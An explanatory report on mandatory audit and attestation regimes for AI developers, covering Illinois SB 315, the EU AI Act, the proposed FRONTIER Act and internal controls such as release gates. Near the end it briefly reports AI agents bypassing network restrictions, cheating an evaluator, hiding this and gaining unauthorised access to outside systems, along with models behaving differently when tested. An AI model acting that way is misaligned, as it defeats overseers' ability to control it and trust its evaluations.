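# Mandatory audit and attestation regimes for AI systems and their legal consequences

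## What an audit and attestation regime consists of

A mandatory audit and attestation regime is a body of law that requires a company to keep evidence for its claims and let an outsider test that evidence. Someone then signs for the result, and a false result carries a penalty. Such regimes are decades old in financial reporting, where investors buy shares based on accounts they cannot check themselves, but they are new for AI. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, under a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026.

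The alternative to mandatory audits is trust-based deployment, in which a developer releases an AI system on its own assurances, with no compulsory outside check. The developer may test carefully and publish its findings, but nobody outside the company has a right to verify them. A good deal of AI law leaves that arrangement in place. California's and New York's statutes and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess and disclose their risks, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), and the developers themselves supply the documents and compliance reports.

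The audit model comes from accounting. In late 2001 Enron, then the seventh largest company in the United States, announced that it was restating $1 billion of earnings, and six weeks later it went bankrupt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit, and the board that oversaw audit firms was funded largely by the profession and had no legal authority, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*. A reform bill was short of time in the Senate when the telephone company WorldCom disclosed, in June 2002, that it had overstated its earnings by more than $3.8 billion. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July. In its report on the bill, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), the Senate Banking Committee blamed "repeated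 failures of audit effectiveness". The act strengthened the existing audit system by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to police the auditors and by requiring an assessment of each company's internal controls (section 404) and personal signatures from senior executives (sections 302 and 906).

### The six links

A hypothetical developer ships 240 updates to its AI model in a year, nearly one every working day, and claims that each passed its misuse tests before release. These tests check whether the model will help someone who wants to do harm, for instance by writing malware. Customers, insurers and the state's attorney general would like to know whether the claim is true, but none of them can see the test results.

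Under a full regime the matter passes through six links, in this order:

1. A claim. The developer states that all 240 updates passed before release.
2. Criteria. A written standard fixes which tests count, what score is a pass and which changes to the model count as an update.
3. Internal controls. A routine inside the company, such as release software that blocks any update without a recorded pass, enforces the rule and leaves a dated record each time.
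4. An audit. An outsider tests the records against the criteria.
5. A signature. A named person or body signs for the result.
6. A legal consequence. If the signed statement is false, a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence can follow.

An audit is an examination of evidence against stated criteria, carried out by someone other than the party that made the claim, that ends in a written opinion. An attestation is a signed statement that something is true, made by a named person or body that can be held accountable for it. Professions use the second term differently. Accountants speak of an "attestation engagement" when they examine a claim that somebody else has made. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines attestation as issuing a statement that requirements have been met, whoever issues it. A chief executive and an auditor can therefore both attest, each to a different statement.

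Auditing a company against its own claims is informative only if those claims are specific enough to be false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, gives the hypothetical example of a developer whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could easily confirm this, but nobody would learn anything from it. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) gives a similar example of the kinds of commitment AI labs have published, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a lab could not breach whatever it did. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that auditors also measure a company against outside standards and good industry practice.

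Criteria define what "passed" means so that two people can agree on it. The US standard for accountants who examine such claims is the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*. Under it, criteria must be relevant, free from bias, complete enough to leave out nothing that would change the conclusion, and precise enough for competent people to make materially similar measurements. If the criteria are too vague for that, the accountant should turn down the work. Its example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by whether it resolved every complaint and another by repeat purchases within three months. Either can be suitable, and the company or whoever hires the accountant chooses which to use.

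The developer with 240 updates could therefore choose an easy test, or decide that small patches are not "updates", and still earn a clean opinion as long as the criteria are suitable. But it should not be able to make these choices after seeing the scores. ISO/IEC call for the requirements to be settled before an audit starts. A pass mark that the developer chooses in December does not test the year's results, because the developer already knows them all.

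Auditors usually examine updates after the fact. The best evidence of how an update was tested in March is whatever the developer recorded at the time, and internal controls produce that record. Without it, an auditor might still rerun the tests on a saved copy of the model, but a good score would show only that the update can pass. It would not show that the developer tested the update before releasing it to the public, which is the claim being audited. A record of what the developer did for 240 updates is also a fairer guide than a rerun to what it will do for the 241st.

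Without an audit, the only people reviewing a developer's records are those with the most reason to read them favorably. Brundage and colleagues call this companies "checking their own homework", and they describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date. An honest developer can miss things too. Suppose its staff review the year's test reports and find a pass in every one. If an engineer released an update without testing it, no report exists for that update, and the review misses it. A careful auditor would start with the log of what reached users and ask for the test behind each entry. Under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), the international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, published in Malaysia by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, omissions count as misstatements, whether intentional or not.

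When nobody signs a false claim, no particular person is responsible for it. The test team may have relied on the release team, and the release team on a dashboard, before the statement went out under the company's name. Accountants won't start an engagement without a responsible party. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor has to identify a party responsible for the matter in question and should obtain that party's written acknowledgement or, failing that, other evidence of responsibility, such as a contract or a statute. The responsible party must not base its claim solely on the auditor's procedures, so a chief executive who signs for the 240 updates needs other grounds for the claim.

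The legal consequence has to come from outside the audit documents. ISO/IEC caution that the assurance in a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". Without a penalty, the other five links still produce information that a customer or insurer may act on, but a developer can stop cooperating and lose only some reputation. Voluntary commitments by AI companies mostly work this way, and Brundage and colleagues call compliance with them uneven.

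### Verifiable and attributable

A well-built regime makes a developer's claim verifiable, meaning that an outsider can check it, and attributable, meaning that a named party answers for it. A regime can also do one without the other. The criteria, the company's records and the audit make the claim verifiable, while the signature and the law behind it make the claim attributable.

Suppose the developer publishes every version of its model along with the full set of misuse tests. Anyone with enough computing power can run the tests and see which versions fail. If nobody at the company ever signed a statement that they pass, a failure is an interesting finding and no more than that, since there is no false statement to hold anyone to. (Other law might still reach the developer if the model did some harm.)

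Now suppose instead that the chief executive signs a statement that all 240 updates passed, but the company keeps no test records and admits no auditors. It is clear whom to sue, but nobody can tell whether there are grounds for a lawsuit, at least until some harm brings the matter to court. Even then, the missing records may protect the executive.

The Enron affair partly fits this second situation. Investors could identify the firm that had vouched for the accounts, Arthur Andersen. But the government prosecuted the firm for shredding documents from the Enron audit, so the case could not settle whether the audit itself had been sound. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and it had to surrender its US accounting licences. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict three years later, too late to save a business that had employed 85,000 people, according to the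 SEC Historical Society.

Verifiability is probably the harder of the two to achieve for AI, because much of the evidence has to stay secret. Publishing a misuse test, for example, would help people get round it. Under the PCAOB standard, if only certain parties have access to the criteria, the auditor should restrict the report to those parties. A developer with a confidential test set could therefore obtain a valid opinion that the public is not supposed to rely on. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors deep access to non-public material, with full reports for the company's board and in some cases for regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. Under that plan, "verifiable" means that some competent outsider can check the claim. Everyone else has to trust that outsider, so the choice of auditor matters a great deal.

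### Evaluations, certificates and state inspections

The word "audit" often covers any outside look at an AI system, which blurs it with activities that answer other questions.

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models and systems or of the organisations that operate them, whereas verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An evaluator with access to one of the 240 updates can report how often it gives dangerous help, which may well be more useful than an audit opinion. Government testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then addressed them. But an evaluation of one update does not show whether the developer tested the other 239.

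An audit can have the opposite gap. If the developer's tests are weak and all 240 updates passed them, the claim is true and the opinion will be clean. The Illinois audit has this limit because, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out, it checks whether the developer complied with its own published safety framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate. A regime can require both checks, and the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would combine them. Accounting has long allowed for this. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, the practitioner in an attestation engagement examines measurements made by the company or another party, while in a "direct engagement" the practitioner also does the measuring.

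An audit is an examination, and a certificate is a statement that may result from it. If the audit ends in an adverse opinion, no certificate follows. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, certification is attestation by a third party, meaning someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user of the product. A company's attestation about itself is called a "declaration", and this includes an attestation by a consultant who acts on the company's behalf and under its control.

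Certificates also apply to the period after they are issued. The issuer repeats its checks to keep a certificate valid, and can suspend or withdraw it. This works better for a product that stays the same than for a model updated 240 times a year, or about every day and a half. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", and they propose that certificates lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail. An audit opinion on last year's 240 releases does not become outdated in quite the same way, because it is a finding about the past, but it does not cover later releases.

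In a state inspection, officials use statutory powers to examine a company and need not wait for it to make a claim. ISO/IEC classes regulators, like purchasers, as "second parties" because they represent the interests of the people who use the product. Brundage and colleagues would still leave most of the examining to private auditors. They argue that private firms can pay higher salaries and grow faster than an agency, and that spreading the authority around makes a politically motivated investigation less likely. The drawback is that a private auditor commonly depends on fees from the company it examines, as Andersen did at Enron. In 2002, Congress chose a mixed system in which private firms continued to audit companies and the PCAOB, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, inspects the firms.

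## What current laws require in Illinois and the European Union

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, usually called SB 315, requires private audits of the largest AI companies. Unlike the system Congress chose for accounting, it creates no public board to license or inspect the auditors. The European Union regulates products instead. Its AI Act requires companies to assess certain AI systems before selling them, and in most cases the company does its own assessment. Neither requirement applies yet. The first EU assessments are due on 2 December 2027, and the Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028.

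### Illinois: a yearly audit of the developer

SB 315 follows earlier disclosure laws for frontier developers in California and New York, with much the same definitions and thresholds. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the compulsory independent audit is Illinois's most notable addition. Digital Policy Alert's policy database entry *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) lists the law as a testing requirement, which is a little misleading because the act prescribes no particular test and sets no pass mark.

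The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and have an audit. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

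Both thresholds are easy to apply, but they measure size rather than risk. The act does not apply at all to a developer that reaches dangerous capabilities with less computing power, and a start-up that spends billions of dollars of investors' money on training needs no audit until its revenue reaches the threshold.

The act also covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover harm from a model that gives bad medical advice to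 thousands of people one at a time.

From 2028 a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities count as dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the review before a release, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside testers and the risks from models that the company uses internally. The developer decides what to write under each heading. For example, it must explain its approach to outside testing, but the act sets no minimum amount of testing.

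The audit formally covers compliance with the whole section of the act that contains these duties, so an auditor can object if a framework omits one of the ten topics or if a report on a new model was late. But most of the substance is in the duty to comply with the framework, and the developer writes those criteria itself. The auditor should report a deviation if the developer with 240 updates promised a misuse test before every release and skipped one, but has nothing to report if the framework permits a recklessly high risk score. Even the auditor's recommendations, which the act calls for, are about better ways to ensure compliance.

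The developer can also change its framework during the year. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, and neither needs state approval. An auditor therefore needs to know which version applied on the day of each release. A developer that finds in March that a new model exceeds its risk limit could raise the limit, release the model and publish its justification in April without departing from the framework in force. Having to make the change and the justification public restrains developers somewhat.

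Under SB 315, a developer that breaches its framework also breaks the law and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. This gives developers a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises. The list of ten topics helps counter this incentive, as does publication, which lets customers and rivals compare frameworks. It will probably not be clear which pressure is stronger until several developers have been audited.

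The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and must employ or contract with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from financial auditing. The act names no standard made for AI.

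An auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The act does not define "materials". Test logs and internal memos clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether an auditor could insist on interviewing engineers or running its own tests on the model. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those precautions are reasonable for files that describe how to get dangerous help from a model, but an auditor that could not copy a test log has less evidence to support its opinion if someone later disputes it.

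The report must contain seven things:

1. A description of whether the developer has substantially complied.
2. Any material deviations, with an explanation of each, the reasons for it and recommendations for better compliance.
3. A detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them real authority.
4. A list of the people who worked on the audit.
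5. The auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have.
6. The method of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.
7. The signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful item for an outsider, because it alone requires the auditor to judge how well the company is run as well as whether it kept its commitments. The act does not define "substantially" or "material", which leaves the auditor a good deal of discretion. One untested update out of 240 might be a trivial lapse or the most important finding of the year, depending on the update. The act also does not require anyone at the developer to sign the report.

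Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

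State officials can also request access to the report, but the act lets the developer redact their copy on the same grounds. The attorney general, who alone can sue under the act, might therefore start with the same redacted report as everyone else, though a lawsuit could presumably uncover the rest. Legislators seem to have expected officials to hold full copies at least sometimes, because they exempted unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests.

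From 2028 a large developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The 30-day publication period starts when the report is delivered, so the first audits could appear well into 2028 or later.

### The European Union: an assessment before sale

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and modelled much of it on the rules for products such as lifts and medical devices. The heaviest duties fall on the provider of a "high-risk" system, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. A system is high-risk if its intended use falls in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A provider can exempt a system in these areas if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow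 procedural task, but the provider must document its reasons. AI is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law already requires an outside assessment of that product.

The provider first sets up a quality management system under Article 17, with written procedures for designing and testing the AI system, handling data, managing risk, reporting incidents and holding staff accountable. It also prepares technical documentation under Article 11, which describes how the particular AI system was built, what data went into it, how it performs and how people are to oversee it. A conformity assessment under Article 43 then checks both against the act's requirements for risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

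Article 43 assigns the assessment as follows:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied official EU standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, where such standards do not exist or the provider has applied them only in part | A notified body |
| The other seven areas, such as hiring, credit and education | The provider |
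| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, normally a notified body |

Under "internal control", the act's term for self-assessment, a provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own documentation and checks that its development process matches that documentation. This is not an audit, because the provider does all the examining. A notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out such assessments, examines the same quality management system and documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, demand further proof and run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and it periodically audits the quality management system afterwards. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public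 supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

A system that ranks job applicants can therefore go on sale in the EU without any outsider having examined it. According to the act's preamble, outside assessment should be limited at first because professional certifiers know product safety, and such systems pose different kinds of risk. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas.

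Article 47 requires the provider to draw up and sign a declaration of conformity for each high-risk system, regardless of who assesses it. By doing so, the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance. The provider then applies the CE marking, and if a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years.

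These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the eight areas and a year later for regulated products. In June 2026 the EU moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, saying that the technical standards were not ready and that member states were late in appointing the authorities and assessment bodies. The standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into something a provider can measure. Without them, every provider of a biometric system would need a notified body at a time when few were available. Illinois has a similar shortage of standards but has left auditors to deal with it themselves.

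### A company every year, or a product before sale

Both laws could apply to the same AI company, but they hardly overlap. EU conformity assessment covers systems with a particular use, not general-purpose models as such. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, but they do not need a notified body or a CE marking to release a model. If another firm turns such a model into a tool for screening job applications, the tool is a high-risk system and that firm has to assess it. Auditors under the Illinois law will examine the company that trained the model and will have no reason to look at the hiring tool.

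The laws also treat changes to a system differently. An Illinois auditor can check whether each of the past year's 240 updates received the tests that the framework required. In the EU, a provider needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification, and changes that it planned for in the original assessment do not count as one. A provider that described its update process well enough at the start might ship 240 updates without a new assessment, though it would still have to monitor the system in use and report serious incidents.

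Failing an assessment has a more immediate legal effect in the European Union than in Illinois. An EU provider may not lawfully sell a high-risk system that fails its assessment, although providers that assess their own systems will rarely announce a failure. In Illinois the assessor is independent, but a developer that receives a highly critical audit report can keep selling its model while the attorney general decides whether to sue.

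### Pending bills in New York and Congress

New York has a disclosure law, the RAISE Act, and pending bills on third-party verification. Any bills that do not pass by the end of 2026 will lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported in September that Virginia and Connecticut had set up working groups and pilot programs on auditing and verification, and that California had approved two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent assessors and a registry of AI auditors.

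The main federal proposal is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), it is a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader package called the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead a group of six sponsors, three from each party. LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, and lists no later action.

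The FRONTIER Act's prospects in this Congress look poor. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Unless both chambers pass the act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse too. The bill still matters because OpenAI and Anthropic, which both backed the Illinois law, want Congress to set national audit standards, and it is the most detailed plan for such standards so far.

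The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in a version dated the day before introduction, sorts developers into three tiers. Every company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It becomes "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The thresholds for "very large" are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The spending test brings well-funded start-ups that Illinois would miss into the "large" tier, but it leaves out a company with $600 million a year in revenue that trained a frontier model on a small budget. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could only raise the thresholds, so the office could not respond if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with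 less computing power.

Large developers would face an annual audit that closely follows the Illinois one, with the same seven items in the report, but with two important differences. The auditor would have a right of access to personnel and systems as well as records, a question the Illinois law leaves open. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation, so the developer would no longer have sole control over the criteria. The effect of this second change would depend on whether the regulations require specific tests and limits or merely repeat the list of topics.

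The bill would also require very large developers to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private assessor, to judge continually whether their safeguards are adequate. This requirement addresses the main weakness of the Illinois audit. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it will correct any faults, and the IVO would have seven more to give a signed opinion on whether those corrections are enough. If new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have to submit a supplemental report within seven days.

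The bill defines safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether faster medical research justifies a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone start an epidemic. Accounting standards require auditors to refuse work when the criteria are this open to interpretation. To limit this problem, the bill requires each IVO to submit its benchmarks and methods with its licence application, and lets the Under Secretary reject any that fall short. IVOs could still apply different standards, and each developer would choose its own IVO.

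An IVO that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO could not stop a release itself, but the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The first suspension could last up to 45 days, and after a written finding the Secretary could extend it for renewable 90-day periods. SB 315 gives Illinois officials no comparable power.

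In return for these duties, the bill would free developers from most state rules on the same subjects. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, third-party audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of the clause's targets, which suggests that "new" does not exempt laws already on the books. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

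SB 315 addresses the same overlap by requiring the state agency to designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent, including on independent audits, and letting a developer satisfy Illinois law by following them. The state audit requirement would remain in force until a federal equivalent existed. Under the FRONTIER Act, state audits could end before federal ones begin. Its bar on state laws would apply from enactment, but the federal audit duty would begin up to a year later, and the IVO assessments would begin only a year after the first assessor with room for a client received its licence. If Congress passed the bill in the summer of 2028, Illinois would have to stop enforcing its audit requirement in its first year, and developers might not need a federal audit until the summer of 2029.

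## Internal controls inside the company

From 2028, an Illinois act will require auditors to assess a large AI developer's internal controls in detail, but it sets no standard for a good control. Accounting has one in the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which US auditors follow when they examine a company's controls over its accounts. It defines the main types of control and the ways they can fail, and much of it applies to AI with little change.

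An internal control requires a company to test whether it is keeping a promise and to record the result, which gives outsiders evidence they can read. If the record is missing, that counts as an audit finding.

### A release gate for 240 updates

The developer with 240 updates could build a release gate, a set of checks that every update must pass before users receive it. Suppose engineers finish an update that makes the model better at fixing code. The release software calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the update's files. A test team that reports to a different executive runs the misuse tests on that exact version. The software records the fingerprint, the score, the current pass mark, the version of the tests and the tester's name. A release manager who neither built nor tested the update then reads the results and approves or rejects the release.

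The software blocks any update that lacks a pass and an approval for the same fingerprint. If an engineer changes one file after the test, the fingerprints no longer match and the update goes back for testing. Everyone can also see from the release manager's name whom to ask about the decision later. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every consequential AI decision have a named owner. It also proposes that, before anyone acts on the decision, there be a record of who challenged it and what they said.

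A developer may need to ship an urgent fix before the full tests finish, for example if attackers find a way to extract customers' data from the model. The release gate could allow this if two senior people approve, give a written reason and have the tests run within 48 hours. Every Monday, someone with no role in releases would review the exceptions and compare the log of what reached users with the test records.

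That reviewer could come from an internal audit team, which examines the company's controls and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a team can see more, and more often, than most outsiders. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that outsiders don't find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

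If six of the 240 updates were released as exceptions, the developer's claim that all of them passed before release is false, and its own records show this. With the gate, the developer can still truthfully make a more modest claim that is much easier to check, namely that 234 updates passed before release and the other six passed within two days afterwards.

### Types of control and degrees of failure

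The parts of the gate correspond to ordinary financial controls:

| Type of control | In a company's accounts | In the release gate |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive: stops an error or fraud before it happens | Payment software holds a large payment until a second person approves it | Release software blocks an update with no recorded pass |
| Detective: finds an error or fraud that has already happened | A clerk compares the bank statement with the ledger each month | A reviewer compares the release log with the test records each Monday |
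| Separation of duties: divides a task so that no one person can both commit and hide a breach | The employee who adds new suppliers cannot pay them | The engineer who builds an update cannot test or approve it |
| Change management: requires approval and a record before anyone alters a system | Nobody edits the accounting software without a test and a sign-off | Nobody edits the model, its filters or the pass mark without approval and a new version number |

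The developer needs both preventive and detective controls because the block only covers updates that pass through the release software. An engineer with direct access to the servers might bypass it, and the Monday comparison would then be the first chance to detect the change.

Auditors judge a control's design and its operation separately. The design is effective if the control would achieve its purpose when competent people with the right authority follow it, and the control operates effectively if such people do follow it. A release gate that lets engineers approve their own updates has a design fault, even if every engineer is conscientious. If the release manager approves updates without opening the test reports, the fault is in the operation. An auditor can check the design with a walkthrough, which follows one update from the first edit to release and includes questioning the staff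 at each step. The auditor can then check the operation on a sample of releases.

A control has a deficiency if its design or operation does not let staff prevent or detect errors in time. Under the PCAOB standard, a deficiency becomes a material weakness when there is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected in time. A "significant deficiency" falls between the two. Severity depends on what could happen, even if it hasn't happened yet. If any engineer can label an update "minor" and skip the gate, the developer may have a material weakness before anyone has used the loophole. One late signature on an update that passed its tests is probably just a deficiency, since a control can have an occasional lapse and still be effective.

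A good outcome does not prove that a control works. A financial auditor may not conclude that a control is effective just because the accounts contain no errors. Likewise, a year without a misuse scandal is weak evidence that the gate on updates works, since the updates may have been harmless or the misuse may have gone unnoticed.

Materiality is harder to judge for AI than for accounts. An accountant can compare a $3 million error with the company's profits, but a developer has no similar scale for comparing an untested change to a cyberattack filter with one to the model's tone of voice. The criteria therefore need to specify in advance which updates matter most.

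### Section 404 and the COSO framework

Under Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Management assessment of internal controls*, a company's annual report must state that management is responsible for adequate controls over financial reporting. It must also include management's assessment of whether those controls were effective at the end of the fiscal year. Section 404(b) requires the firm that audits the accounts to attest to that assessment and report on it. In practice, the auditor tests the controls and gives its own opinion on them, and a single material weakness normally makes that opinion adverse.

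Both conclusions apply to a single date, usually the last day of the year. A company that finds a broken control in June and replaces it can still get a clean opinion in December, provided the new control has run long enough for the auditor to test it. This does limited harm in accounting because the same firm also audits the whole year's accounts. An opinion on a single date would suit the 240 updates badly, because the gate could be working properly on 31 December even if nobody had tested the updates released before June. The Illinois act does not specify whether the auditor's assessment of internal controls covers a date or a period, so auditors should probably state which they used.

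Congress narrowed 404(b) by exempting smaller companies in 2010 and "emerging growth companies" in 2012. In May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring the auditor's attestation only for companies with at least $2 billion of shares in public hands and at least 60 months of public reporting, according to the law firm Venable (2026). Management would still have to make its own assessment (Cooley, 2026). In a letter opposing the proposal in its current form, the law professor Georgiev (2026) estimates that about 81% of domestic companies would have no compulsory attestation, including those already exempt. An AI company that listed its shares in 2026 would not need an attestation until 2031, however large it was.

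Section 404 does not define an effective control, so management and the auditor both need criteria. The PCAOB requires them to use the same recognised framework, and the example in its model report comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations. COSO's framework prescribes no particular software or procedure. It has 17 principles in five components, each of which the developer could apply to its release gate:

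- Control environment: whether executives support a tester who fails an important product.
- Risk assessment: what could go wrong with an update, and whether staff reconsider this when the model changes.
- Control activities: the tests, approvals and blocks.
- Information and communication: whether the full test results reach the release manager.
- Monitoring: the Monday review, and a periodic check that the review itself works.

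*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (COSO, 2026) applies COSO's internal control framework to companies that use generative AI in their own operations, such as bookkeeping. Several of its controls transfer easily to developers of frontier models, though it was not written for them. For example, if an AI tool automatically posts accounting entries when its confidence exceeds a set threshold, any change to that threshold must be approved by several people, logged and followed by a check of sample entries. Changes to the pass mark for a model's misuse test deserve controls at least as strict.

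COSO also warns that generative AI may change what counts as a control failure, because its output varies from one attempt to the next. A model might refuse a dangerous request nine times and answer it the tenth. The rules for the gate should therefore set how many times to repeat each test and how many failures to allow. Otherwise a tester could rerun a failed test until the model passed, without falsifying any score.

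### Controls beyond the release gate

A release gate does not stop someone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies the weight files can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. The developer can limit who has access, require two people to approve a copy, log each use and set alarms for large transfers. Among internal controls, these have the most mature tests. Gomez and colleagues observe that the skills of traditional IT and security auditors transfer well and that AI developers already obtain standard security certifications. An auditor can ask for a list of everyone with access and try to log in as someone who should have none. It is harder to show that the controls would defeat a foreign intelligence service.

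Evaluation controls have to ensure that a score is genuine and belongs to the right model. Fingerprints, fixed test versions and tamper-evident logs can deal with much of the risk from staff, but less of the risk from the model itself. Between May and July 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Accounting offers little help here because invoices, unlike AI models, cannot behave differently when checked. Even genuine results go out of date quickly. Of the three levels of assurance that Gomez and colleagues compare, tests of the model lose their value fastest, as people find new ways around its safeguards, while findings about governance last longest.

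Companies need a named person with the authority to refuse a release. Under Amazon's published framework, senior leaders review the evaluation of a model's safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon 10% for having designated people who can advise and challenge management, because the framework listed several reviewers but no clear role for a challenger. Auditors have established ways to test whether the right people met, saw the evidence and signed, but no settled way to test whether the decision was sound. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved how developers could apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them.

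A developer also needs an approval step before internal use, since its staff may work with a powerful model for months before its public release. At the end of 2025, outside checks largely did not cover this period, according to Gomez and colleagues. The Illinois General Assembly required large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

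Incident escalation is how a warning reaches someone who can act on it. In the OpenAI case, escalation failed after a detective control had partly worked. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Developers can test escalation by planting a realistic warning and timing how long it takes to reach the person who can stop the system. Such drills work less well for kinds of incident that nobody has imagined, but good records at least let developers search for those incidents later. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

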